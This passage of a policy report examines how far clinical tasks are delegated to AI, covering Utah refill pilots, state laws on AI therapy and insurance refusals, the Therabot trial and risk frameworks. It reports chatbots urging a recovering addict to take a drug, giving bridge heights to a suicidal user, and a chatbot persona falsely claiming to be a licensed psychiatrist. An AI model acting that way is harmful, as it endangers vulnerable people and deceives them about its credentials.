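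Doctronic would not have met the first of these thresholds in May, even on the lenient count of 97 percent. Its drug list also includes SSRIs, such as sertraline, so two AIs can renew the same kind of antidepressant in Utah, but only one of them has to reach a set agreement rate. The department nonetheless describes the two programmes' safety standards as consistent.

August AI also has a refill pilot with the same general rules. According to the FAQ, a licensed physician must already have prescribed the drug, and physicians review every refill in the first phase. Another company, Expect Fitness, may use AI to assess patients and guide them through physical therapy exercises. The slides for the medical board mention about 40 more proposals.

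Nolla Health's pilot, which the state had authorised by October 2026, goes further than any of the refill pilots because its AI may diagnose mild acne and issue a first prescription without an earlier decision by a doctor. To limit the danger, the state allows only low-risk topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The AI must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

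| Pilot | What the AI may do | Review before release | Review after release | Required agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month | None in the agreement |
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric drugs | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests, then monthly samples | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe skin treatments | Every prescription in stage one, by two physicians | Weekly reviews, then at least 10% a month | At least 95% |

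Nolla's AI has the hardest task and needs only 95 percent agreement, but the wrong acne cream usually does less harm than the wrong decision about an antidepressant. It also faces stricter review at the start, when two independent physicians must approve each prescription. A severe adverse event at any stage pauses the autonomous pathway and brings back full physician review.

Before Nolla can apply to leave the first stage, it must also show that its AI has missed no "hard stop", such as a pregnancy, across hundreds of cases. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of those patients should have triggered a hard stop, which may be few. If 300 people use the service and 30 of them should have triggered one, the AI's true miss rate could still be almost one in ten even if it caught all 30.

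## Uses forbidden by law: AI therapy and insurance refusals

Utah has suspended rules so that software can renew prescriptions, but other states bar AI by law from certain tasks and decisions, however accurate it becomes. Illinois and Nevada forbid AI to conduct therapy. An Illinois therapist may not let a chatbot counsel a client, even if the therapist watches every message. California lets health insurers use AI to assess requests for treatment, but only a licensed professional may refuse a request on medical grounds.

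### What an Illinois therapist may delegate

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or communicate therapeutically with a client. The Act allows other uses under supervised autonomy. For example, AI may draft a treatment plan, but only if the professional reviews and approves it. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on 1 August 2025, according to Capitol Fax's *It’s a law* (2025), and it took effect immediately.

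The ban on therapeutic communication is broad enough to cover offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress in a clinical or professional setting. If a client tells a clinic's booking chatbot that they can't face coming in this week, a sympathetic reply might be illegal.

Therapists may still delegate to AI administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and what the Act calls supplementary support. Supplementary support includes writing therapy notes, finding referrals and analysing anonymised data on clients' progress. If the software records or transcribes a session, the therapist must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and why, and the client must agree in writing. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as agreement, and the client can withdraw consent later.

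An ambient scribe is therefore legal in therapy if the client consents. It can record that a client said "I feel anxious", but inferring anxiety from the client's voice would probably count as detecting emotion, which the Act forbids even if the therapist checks the result.

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the Act. After a hearing, it can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and circumstances. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy.

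The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so the limits on therapists' use of AI don't seem to apply to psychiatrists. Read literally, the Act would also stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, which legislators can hardly have intended.

### Nevada and the laws of 2026

Nevada's governor signed a ban on AI therapy on 5 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 July, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). Nevada's ban came before the one in Illinois, which press reports often call the first.

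The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, and from letting a system present itself as a therapist. The state can seek up to $15,000 per violation. Clinicians, including psychiatrists, may use AI only for administrative tasks, and their licensing boards can discipline them for going further. A Nevada therapist therefore can't have AI draft a treatment plan, even one the therapist would then approve. Public schools may not use AI to do a counsellor's mental health work.

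*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists seven states with bans by November 2026: Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. But "ban" is too strong for some of these laws. Tennessee only prohibits presenting AI as a therapist, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*. Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont require a qualified professional to provide therapy. Colorado doesn't forbid companies to offer mental health chatbots, but from January 2027 it will bar health plans from paying for AI therapy. Utah expressly allows the chatbots if they disclose that they are AI.

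Colorado's rules for therapists are more flexible than those of Illinois. AI may communicate therapeutically with a client if the therapist takes part in real time, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI*. The law also exempts supervised research and FDA-authorised tools. Licensing boards can discipline therapists who break the rules (Sullivan, 2026, *Behavioral Health Law Ledger*).

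| Use of AI | Illinois | Nevada | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling a client | Forbidden | Forbidden | Only with the therapist taking part in real time |
| Drafting a treatment plan | Therapist must approve it | Forbidden | Therapist must approve it |
| Handling session notes | Allowed, with written consent to record or transcribe | Allowed, but the therapist must check accuracy | Allowed, with written consent to record or transcribe |
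| Detecting emotions | Forbidden | Not among the permitted tasks | No separate ban |
| Sanction | Up to $10,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 for companies, discipline for clinicians | Discipline for clinicians |

California's legislature passed SB 903, which would have barred AI from conducting therapy unless the FDA had cleared it, and required a professional to approve AI's diagnoses, treatment plans and triage decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026 because he thought its broad definitions would harm legitimate clinical tools, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). But he signed AB 1979, which from January 2027 forbids healthcare providers to let AI independently perform clinical functions reserved for licensed professionals. That law should keep unsupervised AI therapists out of California clinics, but it doesn't seem to stop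 companies from offering them directly to the public.

### Why therapy gets a stricter rule

Legislators were responding to reports of chatbots giving dangerous replies. Popular Science's *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* describes a test in which a chatbot acting as a therapist encouraged a user posing as a recovering methamphetamine addict to take "a small hit". In another, researchers told a therapy chatbot they had just lost their job and asked about tall bridges in New York. The chatbot expressed sympathy, then named a bridge and gave the height of its towers. The sponsors of Colorado's law also cited Stanford research that found LLMs expressed stigma towards people with mental illness, according to EIN Presswire's *Legislation to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Signed Into Law*.

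People in a mental health crisis may be less able to recognize bad advice. Human therapists can pick up on tone of voice and body language, which a text chatbot can't. A good therapist also sometimes has to disagree with a patient, but Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at Berkeley, says companies profit from keeping users engaged, including through praise and agreement (Los Angeles Times, *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*, 2026).

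Lawmakers also have a practical reason to forbid the whole task. A physician can correct a draft note before it enters the record, but in therapy the conversation is the treatment, so each reply takes effect as soon as the client reads it. A therapist could approve every message first, but the client would have to wait for each reply, and the therapist would save little time. Colorado's requirement that the therapist take part in real time is safer than leaving the client alone with the software, but it doesn't let one therapist treat many more people.

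Supporters of these laws also have their own interests. The Los Angeles Times reports that therapists' associations and a healthcare workers' union backed SB 903 partly to protect professionals from being replaced. Their safety concerns may still be valid, but these interests are a reason to look at how well the chatbots work.

### The Therabot trial

The best-known evidence comes from Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2025), reports a trial of 210 American adults who had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers recruited them through advertisements on Meta's platforms and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

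Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent for depression, 31 percent for anxiety and 19 percent for eating disorder concerns, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These percentages overstate the benefit because people on the waiting list improved too. After eight weeks, depression scores fell by 7.9 points with Therabot and 4.2 points without it, so about half of the improvement might have happened anyway.

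The trial also reported Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Condition | Effect compared with the waiting list (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Depression | 0.85–0.90 |
| Generalised anxiety | 0.79–0.84 |
| Eating disorder risk | 0.63–0.82 |

These are impressive results for a few weeks of texting, but a waiting list is an easy comparison. Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, rated their own symptoms and may have expected to improve. People told to wait may also put off seeking other help. The trial therefore doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist or better than ChatGPT.

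For many people, however, the realistic alternative is no treatment. The United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, according to Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). A comparison with a waiting list is informative for those patients.

The trial is much weaker evidence about safety. The research team was ready to intervene if a participant was in danger or the chatbot replied badly, and the researchers warn that such systems can be dangerous in a crisis without clinician oversight. A trial of 210 people is also too small to detect rare serious harms. Even if none of the 106 Therabot users had been seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be almost 3 percent, according to the rule of three.

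The results justify more trials, but not yet the sale of unsupervised AI therapy. A temporary ban is defensible on this evidence. But the Illinois and Nevada laws have no expiry date and no exception for research or FDA-authorised products. A national trial like Therabot's might now have to leave out both states. Colorado's exceptions are better because they let researchers gather evidence that could justify relaxing the rules.

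### Chatbots outside the definition

Most people who ask AI for emotional support use general chatbots rather than purpose-built products such as Therabot, and the bans largely don't cover general chatbots. Nevada's ban on offering AI therapy covers only systems "specifically programmed" for it, and Illinois exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. A company can therefore offer a general chatbot that discusses depression as long as it doesn't market the chatbot as a therapist. Illinois's broad definition of therapy might still cover such a chatbot, but a court would have to decide that.

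About 1.2 million people a week share thoughts of suicide with ChatGPT, the Los Angeles Times reports, citing OpenAI. OpenAI says ChatGPT directs them to professionals and crisis lines. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT gave him information about methods. California responded with a separate law on companion chatbots, which requires operators to assess risks and, in certain cases, notify parents if a child threatens self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

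The bans may therefore remove specialised chatbots while leaving people with general ones that nobody designed or tested as treatment. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that Nevada could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. The evidence does not support calling the treatment safe, but the objection has merit where therapists are scarce. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, an EIN Presswire press release supporting SB 903.

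Still, a ban on calling a chatbot a therapist does some good. Someone who believes they are already in treatment may stop looking for a human therapist, and may trust bad advice more because of the title.

### Who may refuse treatment in California

When a doctor requests a treatment or scan, the insurer may check whether it is medically necessary, a process called utilization review. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) allows AI in this process, but the software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must decide whether the care is necessary, after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

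Suppose a doctor requests an MRI for back pain. The insurer's software could collect the records, compare them with the guidelines, identify missing information and draft a summary. Even if it finds that the patient hasn't tried physiotherapy, which the guidelines require, the software can't refuse the scan. A licensed professional must review the case, and may find that the patient has new weakness in one leg, which makes the scan urgent. The insurer normally has five business days to decide once it has the information it needs, and at most 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious danger.

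The law also bars the tool from discriminating or relying solely on data about groups of patients. The insurer must review the tool's performance periodically, and regulators can inspect it.

The law is less clear on whether software may approve a request by itself. Approval is not on the list of things AI may not do, and insurers' staff without a clinical licence may approve requests, which suggests that automatic approval is legal. But the law also reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional, and an approval is arguably such a determination. *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* (Tobey, Birrane and Kopans, 2024) describes the law as barring AI from making these determinations, without limiting this to refusals.

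There are good reasons to treat approvals more leniently than refusals. The patient's doctor has already judged the treatment necessary, so an approval leaves that decision in place, while a refusal overrides it. An insurer whose software wrongly approves a $2,000 scan also loses $2,000, which gives it a strong reason to fix the software. If the software wrongly refuses the scan, the insurer keeps the money unless someone appeals, and the patient bears the harm.

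Insurers' refusals were already unpopular. Insurers denied about a quarter of claims in California in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). Legislators also worried that AI can reinforce human bias while appearing mathematically neutral, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024) warned.

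### When sign-off becomes a formality

California's rule protects patients only if the professional considers the case properly, and the law sets no minimum time for this. In an eight-hour day, a physician can handle 48 refusals at ten minutes each, or 480 at one minute each. An insurer therefore saves a lot of money if its reviewers simply accept the software's recommendations.

Automation bias could make this worse. If the software approves the easy requests, the reviewer sees only those it marked as doubtful and may come to expect to refuse most of them. The physicians in Biro's study overlooked most faulty message drafts, even though they had no financial reason to approve them.

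The law offers some protection against careless sign-off. Written refusals to doctors must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so the doctor can ask that person to explain the decision. The Department of Managed Health Care checks compliance in its regular surveys of health plans and can impose penalties. A wilful violation by a plan is a crime. Even so, the patient or doctor may still have to challenge a bad refusal.

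A dispute over Kaiser Permanente's screening for anxiety and depression shows how hard it is to prove that nobody reviewed a case. A healthcare workers' union complained to regulators that patients who complete an online questionnaire receive a care recommendation instantly, too fast for a professional to have read their answers. Kaiser replied that the tool doesn't use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions or determine medical necessity. Regulators were still investigating in August 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported.

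Requiring too much sign-off can also do harm. The technology group TechNet argued that SB 903 would create a "clinician bottleneck" for tools that help patients reach care sooner, and Newsom objected in his veto message to requiring direct approval of routine screening decisions. This objection to sign-off is stronger for screening than for insurance refusals, because delaying screening postpones care, while reviewing a refusal may restore it.

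### Enforcement and federal opposition

Illinois doesn't appear to have announced any penalty under its Act, and the most prominent cases against chatbot companies rely on older laws. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose platform Character.AI lets users create chatbot characters, for the unlawful practice of medicine. According to National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026), a character called Emilie allegedly told an investigator posing as a patient that it was a licensed psychiatrist and gave an invalid licence number. Mondaq's *No AI Law, No Problem* reports about 45,500 interactions with the character by mid-April and notes that no court had yet ruled on the allegations.

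A month after the lawsuit, a reporter found chatbots on five other sites that also gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that its marketing led people to believe ChatGPT could diagnose medical conditions (Mondaq, *Character Flaw*). In October, eight more states sued the company under consumer protection laws (Associated Press, 2026, *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids*). Older laws work well against false claims and misleading marketing, but they may not apply to a chatbot that gives the same advice without claiming to be a doctor.

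The federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws. A budget bill included a proposed moratorium on them until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal state statutes, which only Congress or the courts can override, and the Illinois, Nevada and California laws remain in force.

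These laws may also be harder to challenge than most AI laws because they regulate licensed professions and insurance, which states have long overseen. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont all passed their therapy laws after the order. The National Law Review reports that several states, including Alabama, Georgia and Indiana, now also require clinicians to be involved when health plans use AI to make clinical decisions, and that two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would set similar rules for group health plans and Medicare Advantage.

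## Choosing a level of delegation for a task

In each of the seven cases, a hospital, a company or a legislature chose a level of delegation for its own reasons. Comparing the cases shows which features of a task tend to go with more autonomy. AI therapy and insurance refusals have separate rows in the table because the two prohibitions work differently.

| Task | Who acts first | When a clinician reviews | What an error can do | Can it be reversed? | Who could notice | Evidence |
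|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | AI drafts | Before signing | Put a false history in the record | Yes, until a colleague relies on it | The physician, who was there | Randomised trials of time and burnout, little on safety |
| Replies to messages | AI drafts | Before sending | Delay urgent care | Often not | The physician, seldom the patient | Small safety simulations, live pilots of use |
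| Diagnostic advice | AI or physician | Before acting on it | Lead to the wrong treatment | Sometimes | A physician who knows the subject | Randomised trials, mostly on written cases |
| Checks in Kenyan clinics | Clinician | During the visit | Miss a mistake or suggest a bad change | Usually, before the patient leaves | The clinician | Two large studies in real clinics |
| History-taking (g-AMIE) | AI interviews | Before the patient gets advice | Miss a symptom | Yes, if someone calls the patient in time | The patient, or a suspicious physician | 60 simulated consultations |
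| Refills in Utah | AI | Before release at first, later afterwards | Continue a harmful drug | The refill yes, a bleed no | Pharmacist or patient | Agreement rates, no comparison group |
| AI therapy | AI, where legal | Usually never | Worsen a crisis | Perhaps not | Often nobody | One trial against a waiting list |
| Insurance refusals | AI may assess | Before the refusal | Deny needed care | On appeal, perhaps too late | Patient and doctor | Denial rates and complaints |

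### What separates the levels

The severity of the worst possible error doesn't determine a task's level of delegation. A mistake on any task in the table could kill someone in a bad case, yet the tasks range from forbidden to almost unsupervised.

A better guide to how much to delegate is whether the AI leaves an earlier clinical decision in place. Utah's refill software continues a drug that a doctor chose, and California's law seems to restrict AI more when it refuses a doctor's request than when it approves one. g-AMIE can question patients freely because a question doesn't commit anyone to a treatment.

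The choice also depends on whether there is time to catch an error and someone able to catch it. A draft note can wait for a signature, but a therapy chatbot's reply has to go out without that delay. Even with enough time, a reviewer needs something to check the output against, and the lack of it is a bigger problem for refills than for visit notes.

*A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* uses similar criteria: the consequences of an error, whether the decision is reversible, and how much human judgement it needs. It bases the level of risk on the clinical situation, not the model's sophistication, so the same output could be acceptable in one setting but not in another. Brender's heart rate example illustrates this. The cases suggest also considering who could notice the error.

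A hospital could apply these criteria in order. If the worst plausible error is minor, or someone is likely to correct it before it does harm, full autonomy with spot checks is reasonable. If an error could do serious harm, a clinician should approve each output, provided they have the time and information to recognise a mistake. If no reviewer could recognise a mistake, the hospital should either give the reviewer a better source to check against or prohibit the use. Good evidence that serious errors are rare and that review adds more errors than it removes could later justify dropping the approval step.

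The cases depart from this pattern in several places, most obviously where the autonomy allowed doesn't match the strength of the evidence. Two large studies support Penda's AI Consult, but it can only raise an alert. Doctronic's contract with Utah leads to full autonomy based on much weaker data. Illinois and Nevada forbid AI therapy, although Therabot did well in a randomised trial. Utah's officials worried more about access to care, while legislators in Illinois and Nevada worried more about dangerous replies.

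Nolla Health's acne software is another exception because it starts a treatment instead of continuing one, though the treatment is low-risk. Hospitals also adopted message drafts early, probably because answering messages looked like clerical work, but a reply that misjudges urgency is hard to correct.

### Three published methods

Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in a comment in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*, sort uses of LLMs into four tiers by the harm they could do. Low-risk uses include scheduling, billing queries and general education about conditions such as asthma. These uses need local procedures and approved prompts, and a person must sign off anything the hospital shares externally. Moderate-risk uses, such as summarising a record, inform care without determining it, and a clinician must confirm each output. High-risk uses, such as recommending a treatment for a particular patient,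 also require formal validation and control over model updates. Critical-risk uses include autonomous diagnosis, autonomous prescribing and mental health chatbots without clinician oversight. Mohammad and colleagues strongly discourage these in routine care without regulatory approval, safety trials and a way for a human to intervene in real time.

These tiers are easy to use, but they are partly defined by autonomy, so a hospital has to decide how much autonomy to give before it can look up the tier. "Non-autonomous" decision support is moderate-risk, for example, and autonomous diagnosis is critical-risk. The critical tier also includes research on patient datasets, where the main danger is to privacy. Still, Doctronic's later phases in Utah would clearly be critical-risk under this framework, and the state planned them without a safety trial.

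Mourão and Juliasse (2026), in *Accountability for large language models in health care*, propose a standard they call earned delegation, under which an LLM may influence care only if three conditions hold together:

- The evidence is proportionate to the clinical stakes and comes from the setting where the hospital will use the model.
- Clinicians have the time, authority and support to question the output and reject it.
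- The vendor, the institution and the clinical service have agreed beforehand who is responsible for each foreseeable failure.

Good performance and good oversight can't substitute for each other. The hospital records its commitments in an accountability charter. In an invented example, a district hospital wants a chatbot to assess how urgently patients need care. Its charter excludes children and patients in a mental health crisis from the chatbot's use. The vendor's safety officer is responsible for the model and its updates, the deputy medical director for approving the use, and the head of emergency services for overrides and incident reports. A clinician still confirms every decision about urgency, so the chatbot has only supervised autonomy even if it meets the requirements for delegation.

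AI Consult comes fairly close to meeting the first two conditions, since Penda tested it in its own clinics and coached clinicians in how to respond. Doctronic falls short on evidence and, under its original terms of service, on responsibility. Few LLMs would do much better. Mourão and Juliasse cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of LLMs, of which 1,048 used real patient data and only 19 were prospective randomised trials. Because "proportionate" sets no numerical threshold, two hospitals could look at the same 250 clean reviews and reach opposite conclusions.

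*Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Scott, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), a review in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, recommends adopting generative AI in five phases. Phase 1 covers documentation and summaries, phase 2 covers operations such as scheduling, and phase 3 covers quality and safety monitoring. Phase 4 covers support for clinical decisions, and phase 5 covers tools that patients use themselves. Patient risk, task complexity and implementation effort rise across the phases, while technical maturity and evidence decline. The review would require clinical trials for high-risk tools in phases 4 and 5, but observational studies may be enough in phases 1 and 2.

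The phases show where a health service should start, but not who should approve the output. The literature search also ended in August 2024, before most of the trials described in earlier sections. Applied to the same tasks, the three methods sometimes give very different results.

| Task | Mohammad and colleagues | Mourão and Juliasse | Scott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | Moderate risk | Not classified | Phase 1 |
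| Discharge summaries | High risk | Not classified | Phase 1 |
| Consent information | High risk | High risk | Phase 1 |
| Symptom checkers for patients | Moderate risk | High risk, if they guide triage | Phase 5 |
| Replies to patients' messages | High risk, if about care plans | Not classified | Phase 5 |

The most instructive disagreement is over discharge summaries. Scott and colleagues put them in the first phase because they are paperwork, and cite a study in which AI summaries were more accurate than junior doctors' in 90 percent of cases. Mohammad and colleagues put them in the high tier, presumably because the next doctor will act on them. Both reasons are valid, but although the likely benefit of a tool is a reason to adopt it early, it doesn't justify checking it less.

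The methods also differ on consent, partly because they address consent to different uses of AI. Scott and colleagues describe a chatbot that puts text a clinician has already verified into plainer language. Mourão and Juliasse consider a model that chooses which facts a patient hears first, which can sway the patient's decision even if every fact is true.

### Telling a patient that a test is normal

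The American Medical Association's council expected LLMs to handle test result notifications soon. None of the seven cases covers telling a patient about a normal result, which looks like the easiest kind of notification. Suppose a 58-year-old man's haemoglobin is 13.6 grams per decilitre, just inside his laboratory's normal range, but was 16 six months ago. The message "Your blood count is normal" would be accurate and could still hide slow bleeding from a bowel tumour.

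Under the four tiers, a standard notice giving the number and the normal range looks like low-risk administration, although a person must approve anything that leaves the hospital. A message that explains what the result means for this man counts as communication about his care, which is in the high tier. In the Australian scheme, the notice resembles the routine administration of phase 2, while the explanation is closer to the patient-facing advice of phase 5. Under earned delegation, the notice might need only light oversight, but the explanation would need local evidence, a clinician with time to check it and a named person responsible if it wrongly reassures him.

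All three methods separate reporting a number from interpreting it and support having a clinician check the interpretation, but none specifies when that check could stop.

A false all-clear is hard to reverse because a patient who believes he is well has no reason to call. He can see his test result but probably doesn't know that the drop matters. Checking whether a value is in range and whether it has changed sharply doesn't require an LLM. A simple program can apply fixed rules and send a sentence that physicians have approved in advance. Such a program could reasonably have full autonomy. An explanation written by an LLM should wait for a clinician's approval, and the hospital should prohibit automatic all-clears for patients with unexplained symptoms or suspected cancer.

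A rough calculation shows why it helps to divide the task this way. Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 normal results a month and ten of them hide a problem. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them all takes 83 hours. If reviewers notice a third of the problems, as the physicians in Biro's study did with faulty drafts, they find about three, or one for every 25 hours of review. Now suppose that 1,000 of the results come from patients with symptoms or suspected cancer, and that these contain eight of the ten problems. Reviewing only those takes about eight hours and still finds two or three. These numbers are invented, but the approach saves time whatever their exact values, as long as the hospital can tell in advance which results are most likely to hide a problem. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) recommends the same approach,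 with extra checks where an error would be most serious.

### What the law fixes in advance

The law can limit a hospital's choice. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must advise a health professional who can independently review the basis for the advice, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. A program that recommends the blood thinner apixaban could qualify if it shows the patient's kidney function, the guideline it used and any missing data, but probably not if it shows only the drug's name.

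The Food and Drug Administration's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, keeps this test. But the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The exemption gives companies a reason to choose supervised autonomy, because software that removes the clinician or advises patients directly can lose the exemption and be regulated as a device. But the test requires only that a clinician could review the advice, even if no one does. The test also works poorly for LLMs, because an LLM can write a persuasive rationale for a wrong answer.

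In August 2026, the agency issued a discussion paper that considered assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed, Axios reported. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel have proposed going further by licensing autonomous clinical AI as states license doctors, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*.

The European Union's AI Act treats clinical AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, or a safety component of one, or if its use is on a list that includes emergency triage. According to Mourão and Juliasse, hospitals must then monitor the system, keep its logs, assign competent people to oversee it and tell patients when it helps make decisions about them. Public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand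 its limits, watch for automation bias, override it and stop it.

The oversight rules don't require a clinician to approve every output, so a hospital could arguably meet them with full autonomy and close monitoring, if other laws allowed it. The high-risk duties also don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

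### Who is liable

*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes a "double bind" for physicians under American malpractice law. They may be responsible if they follow harmful AI advice and also if they ignore helpful advice. If a physician dismisses an AI's suggestion of a blood clot in the lung and the patient dies, the record will show the warning.

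Physicians probably face more legal risk when they follow unusual AI advice than when they reject it and give the usual treatment. Courts generally compare a physician's conduct with what a competent colleague would have done, so an unusual treatment that goes wrong is harder to defend. This encourages physicians to accept AI advice mainly when they already agree with it, which wastes most of its value. The balance of risk could shift if consulting an AI becomes normal practice, because a physician who didn't consult one would then need to explain why.

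In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says Michelle Mello asked him about liability. If the AI was right the last 20 times and the physician has learned to trust it, is it fair that the physician gets sued when it goes wrong? Biro's simulation suggests that this scenario is more than hypothetical.

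Some legal scholars would make liability depend on the system's degree of autonomy, presumably with more of it falling on the company or hospital as the physician's role shrinks. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues object that the boundary between assisting and acting autonomously is disputed. In interviews with 20 developers, clinicians and researchers, they found no shared definition of "agentic" AI, and products sold under that name worked under almost total human oversight. Defining autonomy by who must act before an output takes effect would remove some of this confusion, but even a physician with only ten seconds per case would still count as the decision-maker.

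An accountability charter can help with this problem by settling who investigates a failure, and a contract can settle who pays. But the charter can't stop an injured patient from suing the physician, and a small clinic may struggle to get a large vendor to sign.

### How far delegation should go

So far, the case for supervision has rested on the assumption that a clinician's approval makes care safer. Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla reject that assumption in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026). They argue that LLMs already rival or outperform physicians at five cognitive tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They also argue that the gap will widen as models improve and physicians who depend on them lose skill.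 Once AI is consistently better than a physician, they claim, adding the physician makes the result worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some of these tasks, perhaps many, by 2030.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes evidence comparing AI with physicians. In 159 simulated consultations, raters judged AMIE's questions about the patient's complaint favourably 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for physicians. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9 percent of a 302-case subset. A Microsoft system was correct roughly four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but those physicians couldn't consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as doctors normally would for difficult cases.

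The most relevant result for autonomy comes from a 2023 trial in patients with type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. A poor insulin dose is easier to detect than a wrong diagnosis because patients measure their blood sugar regularly.

John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects that many of the studies were unblinded simulations and that not all of them support the conclusion, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. He also points to research showing that most patients can't communicate effectively with LLMs. Mourão and Juliasse describe what is probably the same study, in which LLMs identified the condition in 94.9 percent of cases when tested alone, but members of the public using them did so in fewer than 34.5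 percent, no better than people using other resources. Emanuel replies that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the prediction is about the next four years. His reply is fair with regard to the models, but better models won't necessarily help patients who leave out the important symptom.

Whyte also told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine. Wachter makes a similar point about doormen, who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived because they also took in parcels and listened to complaints. This is a good argument that physicians will still have work, but a weaker one for having them approve every refill, since someone can be essential to a patient's care without checking each part of it. The association concedes this in its own framework with the Digital Medicine Society. TechTarget reports that the framework's aim "is not to preserve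 every task physicians perform today".

In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla and a co-author concede that physicians working with AI may be a perfectly good way to deliver care, but they object to the rule that doctors must always have the final say.

One disagreement is about whether human review improves accuracy. Emanuel and his co-authors rely on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a comment in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, accepts that such results contradict a long-standing belief in medical informatics that a person with a computer does better than either alone. But it adds that studies of reasoning tasks don't reflect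 the full range of clinical practice.

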